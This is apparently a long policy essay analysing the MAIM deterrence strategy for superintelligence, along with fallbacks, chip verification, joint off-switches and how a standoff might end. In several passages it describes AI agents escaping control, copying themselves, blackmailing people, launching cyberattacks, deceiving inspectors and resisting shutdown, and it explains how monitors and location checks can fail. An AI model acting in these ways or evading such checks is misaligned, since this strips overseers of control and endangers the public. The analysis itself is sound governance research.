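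In the earlier example, attacking became tempting when a government thought its own chance of being attacked was above 40%. If spare sites and backups cut the loss from being attacked first from 50 to 25, the threshold rises to 80%. A resilient country can withstand being wrong for longer, and its government has time to find out who attacked and why. Mazarr also wants the US to keep the ability to retaliate in many ways, so that no attacker could expect to go unpunished.

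The strategy conflicts with itself because Mazarr wants the US to know as much as possible about Chinese AI while concealing parts of its own. If China did the same, each country would hide what the other most needed to see, and the secrecy would increase fear of sudden breakthroughs. Mazarr expects progress to be too slow and uneven for that fear to become overwhelming. But if a recursion took only a few months, the hidden and hardened project would be ideally placed to win.

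Frelinger and Mueller offer a similar strategy in AGI Rideout. In nuclear planning, riding out an attack means absorbing it before responding, instead of launching on the first warning. Under their strategy for AI, the US would make its AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons as those weapons change. They want the US to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, and to keep its leaders' options open. They say explicitly that the strategy is not a plan for winning the race or slowing it.

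Resilience is less demanding than MAIM in one way, because the US could begin without China's agreement and without knowing exactly how far Chinese research had got. But it is more demanding in another, because American engineers would have to keep building defences against weapons that AI was improving at the same time, and a defence that arrives six months late may be useless. If a rival's self-improving AI produced a new kind of weapon every few weeks, resilience could buy time, but the defences might never catch up.

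| | MAIM | Resilient Equilibrium | AGI Rideout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection of AI projects | Enough to stop terrorists, not superpowers | Concealment, dispersal, defences and spares | A more resilient AI ecosystem |
| What should prevent war | States avoid the projects that would provoke attacks | Attacks achieve little and bring retaliation, and both sides promise restraint | Attacks achieve little, and the US can counter AI-enabled weapons |
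| What restrains a race to superintelligence | The threat of sabotage | Very little | Nothing, by design |
| Weak point | A mistaken or early attack | A sudden breakthrough behind strong protection | Weapons that improve faster than the defences |

Protection also costs money, and the companies that own most American datacentres would have to pay much of it. Mueller expects them to resist if they don't see the need, since spare capacity and tighter security slow research. Partial protection may achieve little, because an attacker can look for the remaining weak points. And protection deters only if attacking is expensive, because a hacker who can try again for a few hundred dollars doesn't need a high chance of success.

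Some measures should be acceptable to both camps and would make a mistake easier to survive under any of these policies. Being able to identify the source of a cyberattack makes a victim less likely to blame the wrong country, and it threatens nobody. Backups for power systems and hospitals would limit the harm to the public from an attack on a datacentre, while leaving the datacentre as vulnerable as before.

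The argument over datacentres is harder to settle, partly because people tend to treat vulnerability and visibility as the same thing. Hendrycks and Khoja want projects to be both visible and vulnerable, while Mazarr's proposals would make some of them hidden and hard to attack. A project could also be well protected but open to foreign inspectors. That would reduce false alarms and the fear of a surprise attack, and it would keep out criminals as well as spies. But if the inspectors found an intelligence recursion under way, their government would have no quick way to stop it.

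## What does the plan provide if sabotage fails or deterrence collapses?

*Superintelligence Strategy* has no chapter on what a government can do if its sabotage fails or its threats are ignored. Hendrycks and colleagues address these situations in remarks scattered through the paper. The table collects those remarks by case.

| What has gone wrong | What the paper provides | What a reader has to infer or supply |
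|---|---|---|
| Nobody detects the project | Espionage, inspections and, eventually, AI inspectors | Any response to a project that all of these miss |
| Sabotage only delays the project | The next step on the escalation ladder, ending in broader hostilities | Anything after broader hostilities |
| The rival hardens the project | Agreements not to fortify, sabotage during construction, threats to non-AI assets | What to do about a protected project that is already running |
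| The target retaliates | A ladder that both sides understand, and datacentres far from cities | Whether to hit back, stop or negotiate |
| A third state races | Sabotage by any state that feels threatened, and controls on AI chips | Whether rivals would act together |
| A terrorist group gets dangerous AI | Chip tracking, information security, safeguards on AI systems, a more resilient society | What to do if the group's AI escapes |
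| People have already lost control of an AI | Other AI agents refuse to deal with an AI that has no human owner | How to find the AI, contain it or shut it down |
| One state achieves superintelligence | None | Whether nuclear weapons would still protect the other states |

### While the project is still running

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AI inspectors to detect projects that spies might miss. An AI system inside a datacentre would read the code and commands that run there, and report only whether the site was creating new destabilising models. This would be harder for human inspectors, who might learn or leak secrets. They call the idea speculative, but think it could help if AI development comes to need fewer chips or fewer big sites. Inspectors would still need access, which a government that has hidden a datacentre won't give. If that government's project succeeds, its rivals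 will first learn of it when they face its superintelligence.

If an attack fails or gains only a few months, the plan provides for a stronger one. Hendrycks and colleagues introduce missile strikes with the words "Should these measures falter" and list broader hostilities as the final step. In their later defence of the paper, Hendrycks and Khoja add only that other states could consider "sober next steps" if a rival hardens its project and ignores every warning.

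"Superintelligence Strategy" may mean preventive war as the last resort, though it recommends MAIM partly to make such a war less likely. It may instead mean sanctions, a hostile alliance or the threatened state entering the AI race itself, each of which would need preparation that the paper doesn't describe.

Mowshowitz doubts that the milder attacks would delay a project for long, since developers keep backups, and sees no obvious way for such attacks to stop a large training run indefinitely. Mowshowitz isn't sure how useful a delay of a few months would be. Human saboteurs may also become less effective as AI systems take over more of the work and check it for errors. If so, a government would resort to the most severe attacks sooner in 2028 than it would have in 2025.

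The provisions against hardening mostly apply before a state has finished fortifying its datacentres. Hendrycks and colleagues want formal understandings against such fortification, because even rumours of a bunker could frighten a rival. Once a bunker is complete and running, an attacker can still use disloyal insiders, hackers and threats against the state's other assets. Superintelligence Strategy doesn't rank these options or explain what to do if the state has prepared for all of them.

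If sabotage provokes retaliation, *Superintelligence Strategy* relies on the shared escalation ladder and remote datacentres to limit the damage. In a passage on drones, it also recommends crisis hotlines, routine exchanges between armed forces, and human approval of any severe or escalatory attack that a military AI proposes. A government could use all of these in a crisis over AI sabotage, though the paper doesn't make that connection. It also offers no advice for a saboteur that has just lost a datacentre to retaliation.

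Superintelligence Strategy also suggests a different sort of fallback. Its list of ways to make MAIM more stable includes "joint off-switches", which it describes as multilateral maiming. It doesn't explain who would control such a switch or how it would work. If the US and China had built one before a crisis, either might be able to stop a dangerous project without escalating to a cyberattack or a missile strike.

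### When a third state or a terrorist group races

Hendrycks and colleagues expect a project to suffer sabotage if any rival considers it an unacceptable risk, so MAIM covers other states as well as the US and China. If a smaller country started an intelligence recursion, both superpowers would have a motive to stop it, and each would probably find that country an easier target than the other superpower. The paper doesn't discuss whether they would work together. Each might suspect the other of secretly backing the project or planning to take it over.

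Threats are less likely to deter terrorists and small pariah states, so Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep advanced chips away from them. A seller would need a licence that identifies the chips, the buyer and any planned transfers. Officers would visit datacentres to check that the chips were still there, and tamper-evident cameras would monitor them between visits. The paper's example of diversion is a company in Singapore that buys chips legally and then reroutes them to China.

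Chips could also enforce some of the rules themselves. A chip can estimate its location, to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, by measuring how long signals take to reach it from several known points. New firmware could make it shut down if it crossed a prohibited border or failed to get regular permission from its supplier to keep running. Hendrycks and colleagues want this to reduce the number of smuggled chips that still work, though they don't expect it to be perfect.

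*Superintelligence Strategy* also plans for the failure of nonproliferation controls. It treats nonproliferation as a temporary measure that gives policymakers time to strengthen critical infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. A stock of masks, for example, would limit the harm from an engineered virus even if the controls had failed to keep AI from the virus's makers. The chapter on deterrence offers no comparable fallback for a government that has failed to stop a rival's intelligence recursion.

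### When control is lost or one state wins

Hendrycks and colleagues are very pessimistic about recovering from a loss of control. They consider losing control the default outcome of a full-speed recursion, and write that afterwards "we cannot revert to a safer configuration." A single powerful AI on the loose might be enough to cause this. They also describe a slower route, in which people rely on AI for so much of the economy that switching it off would destroy their livelihoods.

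Superintelligence Strategy includes only one measure that would act against an AI already at large, in a passage on legal rules for AI agents. Each agent would have an identifier that links it to a person or company, and other agents would refuse to trade with any agent that lacked one. Mowshowitz noticed that the paper doesn't otherwise discuss what to do about an agent outside human control.

Refusing to do business with an escaped AI works much like economic sanctions. But Hendrycks and colleagues base their picture of how such an AI might support itself on North Korea, which has stolen billions of dollars through hacking while under some of the heaviest sanctions in the world. They suggest an escaped AI could do the same, copy itself to scattered datacentres, and blackmail people who got in its way. Refusing to do business with it might slow it down, but would be unlikely to stop it.

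The paper makes no provision for other states if one achieves superintelligence and keeps control of it. Hendrycks and colleagues write that MAIM exists alongside MAD and doesn't replace it, so rivals would presumably still have their nuclear weapons. They also write that a superintelligence might quickly design a complete missile defence, but that building it could still depend on the country's factories. This suggests that the other states would have some time to bargain, attack or strengthen their arsenals.

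States might not have enough time to adapt their strategic forces. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) illustrates how slowly these forces change with America's new Columbia-class submarines. It reports that construction of the first one formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and that the class should serve until late in the century. If a rival's AI discovered a way to track submarines, the US could hardly design and build a replacement in time. It isn't clear that any change to the existing forces would protect them from weaknesses that AI might find.

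Tan's model assumes that the leader's AI dominates the second-place state in every field, leaving that state without a credible second strike. Fearon's case for the durability of nuclear deterrence is a serious argument against this assumption, but a government planning for the collapse of MAIM can't know whether Tan or Fearon is right. It may also need a fallback for a long time because, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out in *Against racing to AGI*, several kinds of AI catastrophe could happen long after the first AGI.

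### Two threats with a single answer

Near the end of the chapter on competitiveness, Hendrycks and colleagues match six threats to the parts of their strategy. They list competitiveness as the response to the shifting basis of economic power and the gradual erosion of human control, and nonproliferation as the response to terrorism and unleashed AI agents. They list only deterrence for destabilising superweapons and loss of control of a recursion.

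Both of these threats could do permanent harm. A state with a monopoly on superweapons might establish an "unshakable totalitarian regime", and *Superintelligence Strategy* says there may be only one chance to keep a recursion under control. In less dangerous cases, deterrence can recover after it fails. After a cyberattack on its power grid, a country can repair the grid, punish the attacker and make its next threat more believable. A government can't do this after a recursion has escaped control, so it needs either a deterrent that almost never fails or a fallback.

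Hendrycks and colleagues accept this reasoning when they write about terrorism. They compare safeguards against misuse to slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places, so that one slice blocks what gets through another. They assume no single measure can deal with every weakness, and recommend using several at once.

The list of threats and answers in "Superintelligence Strategy" is simpler than the rest of the paper. The nonproliferation chapter describes safeguards for an intelligence recursion, and the appendix suggests measuring the share of computing power that developers spend on improving those safeguards. The paper therefore has a fallback against loss of control. It has less against superweapons, apart from general advice to build drones and cyberweapons and bring AI into the armed forces.

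The list's treatment of unleashed agents now looks outdated. Nonproliferation aims to keep AI from rogue actors, but Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*, reported that OpenAI's and Anthropic's own agents had reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies.

### How backups fail together

A backup is useful only if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the thing it backs up. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, an earthquake cut off grid power, and the tsunami it caused flooded most of the emergency generators. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, which the International Electrotechnical Commission defines in Electropedia's *common cause failures* (2015) as the failure of several items, otherwise considered independent, from a single cause.

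*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares one safety technique that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, the chance is 10%, so using all ten is no safer than using one of them.

*The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) describes a nuclear safety database that nine countries maintain. It holds 2,197 events in which a shared cause damaged or threatened two or more similar components, and in 173 of them every redundant component failed. The main causes of those complete failures were human actions in designing or operating the equipment, rather than manufacturing faults. Another nine events affected different types of equipment, typically involving electrical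 power, emergency generators or connected pipes. These are especially worrying because one event can disable several safety functions.

The parts of *Superintelligence Strategy* look different from one another, but one thing they share is a reliance on intelligence about the rival. The escalation ladder seems to include several fallback options, since a cyberattack might succeed after covert sabotage has failed. But an attacker that hasn't noticed a project can't use any of them.

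Suppose that covert sabotage, cyberattacks, missile strikes and broader hostilities each have a 50% chance of failing. If they failed independently, all four would fail about 6% of the time. If there is also a 20% chance that nobody notices the project, the overall chance of failure rises to 25%. Adding a fifth kind of attack, as good as the others, would reduce that only to 22.5%, so better detection would help far more.

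Many of the measures also depend on the rival's cooperation. If an American cyberattack led Beijing to break off contact, the US might lose its inspections, its understanding about hardening and any joint off-switch at once. Hendrycks and colleagues would answer that enemies can cooperate when it serves both. The US worked with both the Soviet Union and China to control nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and after the Soviet collapse it helped secure dangerous materials in Russia. This history is a good reason to expect that China would keep guarding its chips against terrorists during a crisis, but a weaker reason to expect that it would keep letting American inspectors into datacentres that the US had just attacked.

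### Safeguards in a race

Safeguards on the AI systems themselves are the most direct backup defence against a runaway recursion, and Hendrycks and colleagues propose three groups of them. First, developers could train the AIs to be more honest, give them only short tasks and limit their ability to hack. Second, they could cut the datacentre's connections to the outside world and restrict what the AIs know about their own situation. Third, they could monitor the AIs with lie detectors, have AIs check one another's code, and let people review the results.

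Superintelligence Strategy doesn't claim this would be enough. The AIs would change quickly, so the safeguards would have to change with them, and AIs would have to do much of the research on improving the safeguards. Careful human review would be the final backstop, but it would hold the project to roughly human speed. Mowshowitz isn't impressed by the proposals, and adds that good answers to the control problem would be an argument for going ahead with superintelligence, not for MAIM.

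Using many AIs to check one another doesn't guarantee independent checks. If the monitors are copies of the AI that does the research, they may miss the same things, just as a second machine adds little protection if it runs the same faulty program as the first. In the nuclear database, every redundant component failed in five of the ten events involving digital control systems, though ten events are too few to establish a rate.

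Dung and Mai looked for shared weaknesses in seven methods of alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. They tentatively concluded that many of the methods could fail under the same conditions, though they also found notable differences. Two of the conditions they examined are a developer's unwillingness to make sacrifices for safety and a sudden jump in AI capability. Both might well be present if a state starts a recursion despite its rivals' threats.

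Hendrycks and colleagues expect competition to produce this unwillingness. They want governments to keep the risk of losing control of their AI close to three in a million, the limit the physicist Arthur Compton set for the danger that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. But they think officials who fear losing a race might accept a risk of at least 10%.

The fear that makes a state ignore the threat of sabotage could also make it neglect its own safeguards. Suppose deterrence has a 30% chance of failing, and safeguards would fail in 30% of all the recursions that anyone might run. If the two failures were independent, the chance of losing control would be 9%. But the safeguards are needed only when deterrence has failed, and by then the project is likely to be rushed. If they fail in 80% of those cases, the chance is 24%.

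Sabotage could make this worse. An attacker who tampers with a model to degrade its performance may also damage its honesty or obedience, and a developer under attack may decide it has no time for slow human checks.

### What would survive a collapse of deterrence

Chip controls should survive better than inspections, because the US can restrict its own exports without China's agreement. If firmware made chips need regular permission to run, the supplier could also hinder a hostile project by refusing permission. Hendrycks and colleagues propose this feature for use against smugglers, so applying it to a rival superpower is an inference. It would work only on chips that already had the firmware, and only if their owner couldn't remove it. It also wouldn't restrain an American project, or a Chinese one that ran on Chinese chips.

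Hendrycks and colleagues want information security to stop terrorists, not superpowers, so it would provide little protection against a rival state. But they suggest that companies could publicly claim, truthfully or not, to have hidden backdoors in their models, which might make a thief afraid to use a stolen copy.

The weakness could even help if one state reached superintelligence first, because its rivals might steal the model and prevent a monopoly. But this fallback would be dangerous, since more governments would then have a superintelligence, and each could lose control of it.

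Domestic chip factories are the clearest example of a measure meant to withstand a crisis. Hendrycks and colleagues report that many analysts see at least a 10% chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan within ten years. They think an invasion would harm Western AI much more than Chinese AI and could leave China dominant. If an AI race turned a Taiwan crisis into war, as Rendall and colleagues fear, the same crisis could end both mutual restraint and the West's supply of new chips. Factories in America or Europe would let the West keep making chips even if restraint collapsed.

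But the factories would only keep the West in the competition. They wouldn't stop a rival's recursion or recover an escaped AI, and they would give Western governments more computing power for a race of their own. They could also be targets, since Hendrycks and colleagues list insiders at chip factories as one means of covert sabotage.

### MIRI's analysis of a world under threat of sabotage

Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI examined a similar strategy in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (May 2025). In their Threat of Sabotage scenario, countries hold back their AI projects because each threatens to sabotage the others. They compare it with three other scenarios. In one, the US government races for control of advanced AI, and in another, governments leave private companies largely alone. In the third, which they prefer, countries build an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal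 and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development on demand, and eventually use it for a worldwide halt.

*Superintelligence Strategy* rates how much risk each option would involve. "Lock-in" means the world gets stuck with harmful values or conditions, such as a permanent dictatorship.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
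| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Private development with light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are the judgements of Barnett and Scher, who already favour a halt. The low ratings in the first row assume that countries build the Off Switch and use it. Barnett and Scher admit that the Off Switch would be difficult to implement and isn't a complete strategy. They rate sabotage as safer than a national race in every category except misuse and war, where they rate the two the same.

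Barnett and Scher go further than Hendrycks and colleagues, suggesting that countries make such a world more stable by lengthening breakout times as well as improving monitoring. Countries could dismantle datacentres and chip factories, as naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. If AI systems could already automate research, countries might have to delete them and return to weaker ones. Barnett and Scher think it would be difficult to verify that a country had done so.

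"Superintelligence Strategy" also considers whether states could run out of ways to sabotage each other. Since each attack tends to expose the method it uses, the number of working methods might fall to zero. Attackers may find new ones, perhaps with AI's help. But if defenders fix vulnerabilities faster than attackers find them, deterrence could weaken each year without anyone deciding to end it. Governments may also be too slow to prepare sabotage.

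Even if the US and China convinced each other that neither would use AI to seize dominance, and so had less reason to sabotage each other, their companies might still rush towards superintelligence for profit and lose control of it. Barnett and Scher conclude that the threat of sabotage should lead to an Off Switch. They don't have a finished emergency plan either. Their agenda of about 400 research questions includes how governments should respond to an AI emergency and what de-escalation would look like.

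### Buying time

Hendrycks and Khoja's best answer to these gaps is that MAIM "does not need to prevent ASI development" to be useful. It only has to delay development long enough for states to reach an arrangement they can verify. Hendrycks and colleagues had already written that the standoff is "not meant to persist for decades". On this view, delay is the plan's purpose, so showing that sabotage only delays superintelligence does not refute the plan.

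This is a strong reply to anyone who judges MAIM as a permanent barrier. The other strategies have no better fallback. A government that loses an all-out race is in the same position as one whose sabotage failed, and it may have helped bring the danger sooner. A moratorium enforced by airstrikes, as Yudkowsky proposes, would rely on much the same attacks as MAIM.

The reply works less well if deterrence collapses before states have built anything to replace it. The plan then has the least to offer when the danger is greatest, because a rival is running a recursion and the attacks have failed. Mowshowitz doubts that MAIM is the default and expects it to be hard to maintain, but he still thinks it important to have the ability to sabotage "in your back pocket". That is a reason to prepare both for sabotage and for its failure.

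Governments could do some of this without a rival's consent. They could strengthen power networks and hospitals, write plans for an escaped AI before one exists, and fund alternative ways to train AI. Dung and Mai recommend keeping such methods in reserve, so that if AI systems began to resist being shut down, developers could switch to one that made this less likely. A joint off-switch would need the rival's help, and the two countries would have to build it while they still trusted each other enough to let foreign engineers near their datacentres.

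## How is the standoff supposed to end?

Hendrycks and colleagues sketch a gradual route out of the standoff. States start by spying on one another and threatening sabotage. Since any of them could lose a harmless project to a mistaken attack, they let rivals check what their datacentres are doing. Shared ways of stopping a project, such as a joint off-switch, then reduce the need for cyberattacks and missile strikes. Meanwhile AI makes countries richer, their leaders see more to gain from trade than from rivalry, and relations ease into détente. In that calmer period the states could run an intelligence recursion after all. They would proceed slowly under the supervision of several governments, with very little tolerance for risk and a negotiated agreement on how to share the benefits.

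The plan opposes a fast recursion run by one state alone, but it doesn't rule out superintelligence permanently. A government that wants superintelligence some day could still accept the plan. The paper gives the later stages only a few sentences, and most of the conditions in this table are inferences.

| Stage | What has to be true for it to work and lead on |
|---|---|
| Fear of sabotage | Each state thinks that its rivals can attack, and that opening up would make an attack less likely |
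| Verification supplements spying | The checks catch forbidden projects, including undeclared ones, without giving away secrets that the host must protect |
| Joint off-switches supplement unilateral attacks | An offender can't block the switch, and nobody can use it for blackmail |
| Growth and détente | Countries grow richer together, without one pulling far ahead |
| A slow, supervised recursion | The supervisors can follow the research and stop it in time, nobody runs a faster one in secret, and the host country can't seize the result |

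### Finding the chips

A location check works because nothing travels faster than light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond. If a reply takes four milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 km away by fibre, since the signal had to go there and back. A smuggler can slow the reply down, which makes the chip look farther away, but can't speed it up. A chip registered in Singapore but running in Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, would need at least 38 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore.

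The check fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key, because a cheap computer in Singapore could then respond in its place. The check also needs a rule for chips that don't respond at all. Treating a missing response as a violation would catch smugglers, but it would also flag military datacentres that stay off the internet for good reasons.

Knowing where chips are mainly helps to find datacentres that a government hasn't declared, which inspectors would otherwise never enter, though it doesn't show what the chips are doing. A government can sign a treaty and still cheat. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly ran a weapons programme with about 40,000 staff, and Western governments learned its true size only from defectors.

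Inspectors could compare the number of AI chips that factories had shipped with the number at declared sites. Suppose factories have shipped a million chips and inspectors find 960,000. If each copy of an AI researcher needed four chips, the missing 40,000 could run the 10,000 copies in the paper's illustration of a recursion. If better methods cut the hardware needed tenfold every year, 400 missing chips would be enough two years later.

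### Inspectors that report only a verdict

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued that states seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though doing so would save both sides money, because of the problem of monitoring. An agreement needs enough openness to show that nobody is cheating, but that much openness can make a country easier to attack. Sometimes no level of openness is both sufficient and safe, so the states keep arming. Coe and Vaynman found evidence of this problem in Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, in the great powers' rivalry between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

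MAIM probably makes the problem worse. A foreign inspector in a datacentre could learn the developer's methods and also which cooling system would be easiest to disable, and the inspector's government has signalled that it is prepared to sabotage the datacentre.

Hendrycks and colleagues hope that AI inspectors can ease this tension, because an AI could read everything while revealing almost nothing. The two governments would first examine the inspecting system together, then install it on a sealed machine inside the datacentre. Its only output would be "compliant" or "violation". One verdict a month would reveal at most 12 bits of information a year, about enough to spell two letters and far less than a human inspector would remember after one afternoon.

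Limiting the output doesn't make the verdict reliable. The host has to believe the inspector contains no hidden means of sabotage, and the other government has to believe the host isn't feeding the inspector false records. A country with much better AI might be able to hide a flaw the other country's engineers couldn't find. The AIs doing the research might also learn to deceive the inspector, with or without their owner's knowledge.

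A one-word verdict also gives a government little information in a crisis. If the inspector reported a violation in an American datacentre and Washington denied it, Beijing would have no evidence to show its allies, or even its own generals. The agreement would need a second step for this case, perhaps a visit by human experts to examine only the disputed records. That step would expose some secrets, but only after a violation had been reported.

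### Who can press the switch?

A joint off-switch could build on the firmware that would shut down smuggled chips, but if only two governments controlled it, it would be open to either blackmail or a veto. If each weekly permission to run needed signatures from both Washington and Beijing, either government could stop the other's chips by refusing to sign. It could use that power to threaten the other's banks and hospitals during a dispute over tariffs. If instead both governments had to agree before anyone could stop a chip, the one running the forbidden recursion would refuse.

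Restricting the switch to the largest research clusters would lower the stakes, since banks and hospitals could keep running, but a recursion might then move to smaller sites. Anyone who stole the signing keys would also have a very powerful weapon. Still, if the alarm turns out to be false, the switch has a great advantage over missiles, because nobody has died and the chips can be running again the same day.

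### Bringing in more states

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a 2026 proposal, avoids the two-member problem by adding members. States would place most of their frontier computing power under a new international body, which would gather it at a few monitored sites and develop AI there. The body would punish violations by restricting a state's access first to the body's best models, then to all its advanced models, and finally to computing power in general.

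Member states would also hold their own off-switches, which a minority could trigger. The proposal gives a threshold of about 30% as an illustration. With 20 members, any six could halt a project, and an offender would need 14 allies to prevent it. The low threshold makes a cover-up harder, but it also means that six governments with a grudge could stop everyone's work. As a last resort, a state could bomb the sites, which would be far from cities for that reason. This is a safeguard against the international body itself, in case one country captured it or its leaders abused their power.

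The proposal adds an institution that could run a shared recursion, which *Superintelligence Strategy* lacks. It also extends monitoring beyond how states develop AI to how they use it. Smaller countries would get a vote, and members would eventually receive computing power under quotas based on population and need.

Getting the US to join is the hard part, since it would be giving up its lead. The proposal would start with a European coalition and have willing states announce, in deliberately vague terms, when they would intervene against dangerous AI projects. The warnings would apply to allies too, so France might in effect be threatening American datacentres. The proposal ends with uncertainty about whether the approach would do more good than harm.

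Its historical model is the European Coal and Steel Community, which six countries agreed to create eleven months after France proposed it in May 1950. That shows how fast governments can pool an important industry soon after a war. But the six were not nuclear rivals, and none had to give up a commanding lead in a technology that might decide its survival.

If no such body exists when AIs begin to do a substantial share of AI research, the proposal's second choice is an American-led alliance of democracies that would pool chips and talent and pause near that point. China could easily mistake this for the bid for dominance that MAIM is meant to deter, especially if the pause were hard to verify.

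### How ready were the tools?

In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja described the research on verification as "early yet promising" and expected verification to supplement spying and sabotage "eventually". Location checks were the most developed. That December, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, confirmed that it had built software that uses reply times to estimate which country a chip is in. Customers would choose whether to install it, so it fell far short of a check that would work on an unwilling government.

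On 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The think tank IFP counts more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies behind the request. It recommends that the US use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes work together on the technical capacity for them, which suggests that they don't yet have that capacity.

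Human inspection had advanced further. METR's staff had worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, though at the company's invitation, and they had not established how fast its research was going. AI inspectors and joint off-switches were still proposals, and both would have to withstand tampering by a superpower before either government could rely on them.

### Do threats open doors or close them?

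Hendrycks and Khoja call deterrence an "organic pathway" to cooperation. They argue that governments won't hurry to adopt verification without a strong reason, and that the danger of sabotage gives them one. The opposite view is that a threatened state will turn to concealment, a strategy that Wildeford and Delaney describe.

A simple comparison shows when each view should be right. Let *h* be the chance of an attack on a project whose owner keeps it closed, *o* the chance if its owner opens it to inspection, *L* the loss from an attack, and *T* the value of the secrets that inspection gives away. Opening up pays when

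(*h* − *o*)*L* > *T*

Suppose an attack would do 100 units of damage, and inspection would expose secrets worth 10 but cut the chance of attack from 20% to 5%. Inspection then reduces the expected damage by 15, which is more than the secrets are worth, so the state should let the inspectors in. If the inspectors would use what they saw to plan better sabotage, the chance of attack might fall only to 12%. The expected damage would then fall by 8, and the state should keep them out. An AI inspector that reduced the loss of secrets to 3 would make inspection worthwhile again, so the organic pathway depends on tools that don't yet exist.

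All this assumes that the project is harmless. If the owner is already running a forbidden recursion, inspection would almost certainly lead to an attack, so the owner must either stop or hide the work. Threats may therefore persuade states with harmless projects to be more open while making the states that most need inspection more secretive.

The Open Skies Treaty, which Hendrycks and colleagues use as a model for mutual observation, is awkward evidence for their sequence because tensions eased before the countries agreed to openness. President Eisenhower proposed mutual observation flights in 1955, when both superpowers had good reason to fear a surprise attack, and the Soviet Union rejected them as spying. Countries signed the treaty only in 1992, after the Cold War had ended.

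The ABM Treaty gives the pathway better support. In 1972 the US and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's spy satellites or deliberately conceal things from them. This let them check on each other without letting inspectors in, even though they were still enemies. An equivalent for AI might be a promise not to disguise datacentres or their power supplies. That would be much easier to agree on than inspections, though satellites still couldn't show who was directing the research.

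The threat of an attack may persuade a government to admit inspectors, but even a limited attack can lead it to expel them. Israel and the US bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and within weeks Iran suspended cooperation with the United Nations' nuclear inspectors.

### From détente to a shared recursion

The path's later stages need more than good tools, because growth doesn't reliably produce friendship between countries. Britain and Germany traded heavily with each other until they went to war in 1914. AI could also enrich one country much faster than another, and the Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy makes a good case that this would matter even if every state had equally capable AI. A country that let AIs run its factories with the least human oversight might grow fastest, and it could quickly switch those factories to making weapons. Rivals would feel pressure to copy it,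 so even if states agreed to a truce over AI research, they could still race to automate everything else.

A slow recursion would also increase the reward for cheating. If superintelligence needed ten more years of research at the human pace, a supervised project working at twice that pace would take five years, while a secret one that skipped the safety checks and worked at ten times the human pace would take one. The secret project could start three years after the supervised one and still finish first. Inspectors would therefore need to be better at finding hidden projects during the détente than during the standoff, just when governments might want to relax.

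Some country would also have to host the work, and its government might expel the foreign supervisors as soon as the work succeeded. A working off-switch would help, provided the other states used it before the new system could disable it. The participants would need to agree in advance on how to divide the benefits, because the host would have little reason to bargain afterwards.

### What governments were saying in late 2026

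In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI companies to slow down (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had launched cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, and thought an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

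Amodei's plan would first put outside evaluators inside AI companies, then have companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". This resembles the exit path, but it can start without threats because companies can invite evaluators in, as Anthropic did.

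In November 2026, Amodei added a proposal for speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The final step in the essay is coordination with China on safety while the US keeps its export controls. Amodei wants pacing to preserve the American lead, so Beijing might see the offer as a request to stay behind. MAIM, by contrast, is supposed to stop either country from pulling far ahead.

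Amodei still rejects a halt because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that it can be built safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it. A supervised recursion depends on much the same optimism, since supervision doesn't help if nobody knows how to make the resulting AI safe.

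The American and Chinese governments had moved more cautiously. In early September, all the G20's members, including China, backed an American-led approach that favours existing regulators over new AI watchdogs, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026). But the same week, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster accused the US of using safety boundaries to assert control over the technology, as The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reported. A government that believes this will probably suspect foreign inspectors of serving the same purpose.

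The Center for American Progress, a think tank, urged the United States and China to explore pacing in their talks that month. Donald Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington produced more modest results. The two leaders agreed to open a communication channel for AI incidents and to use the term "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

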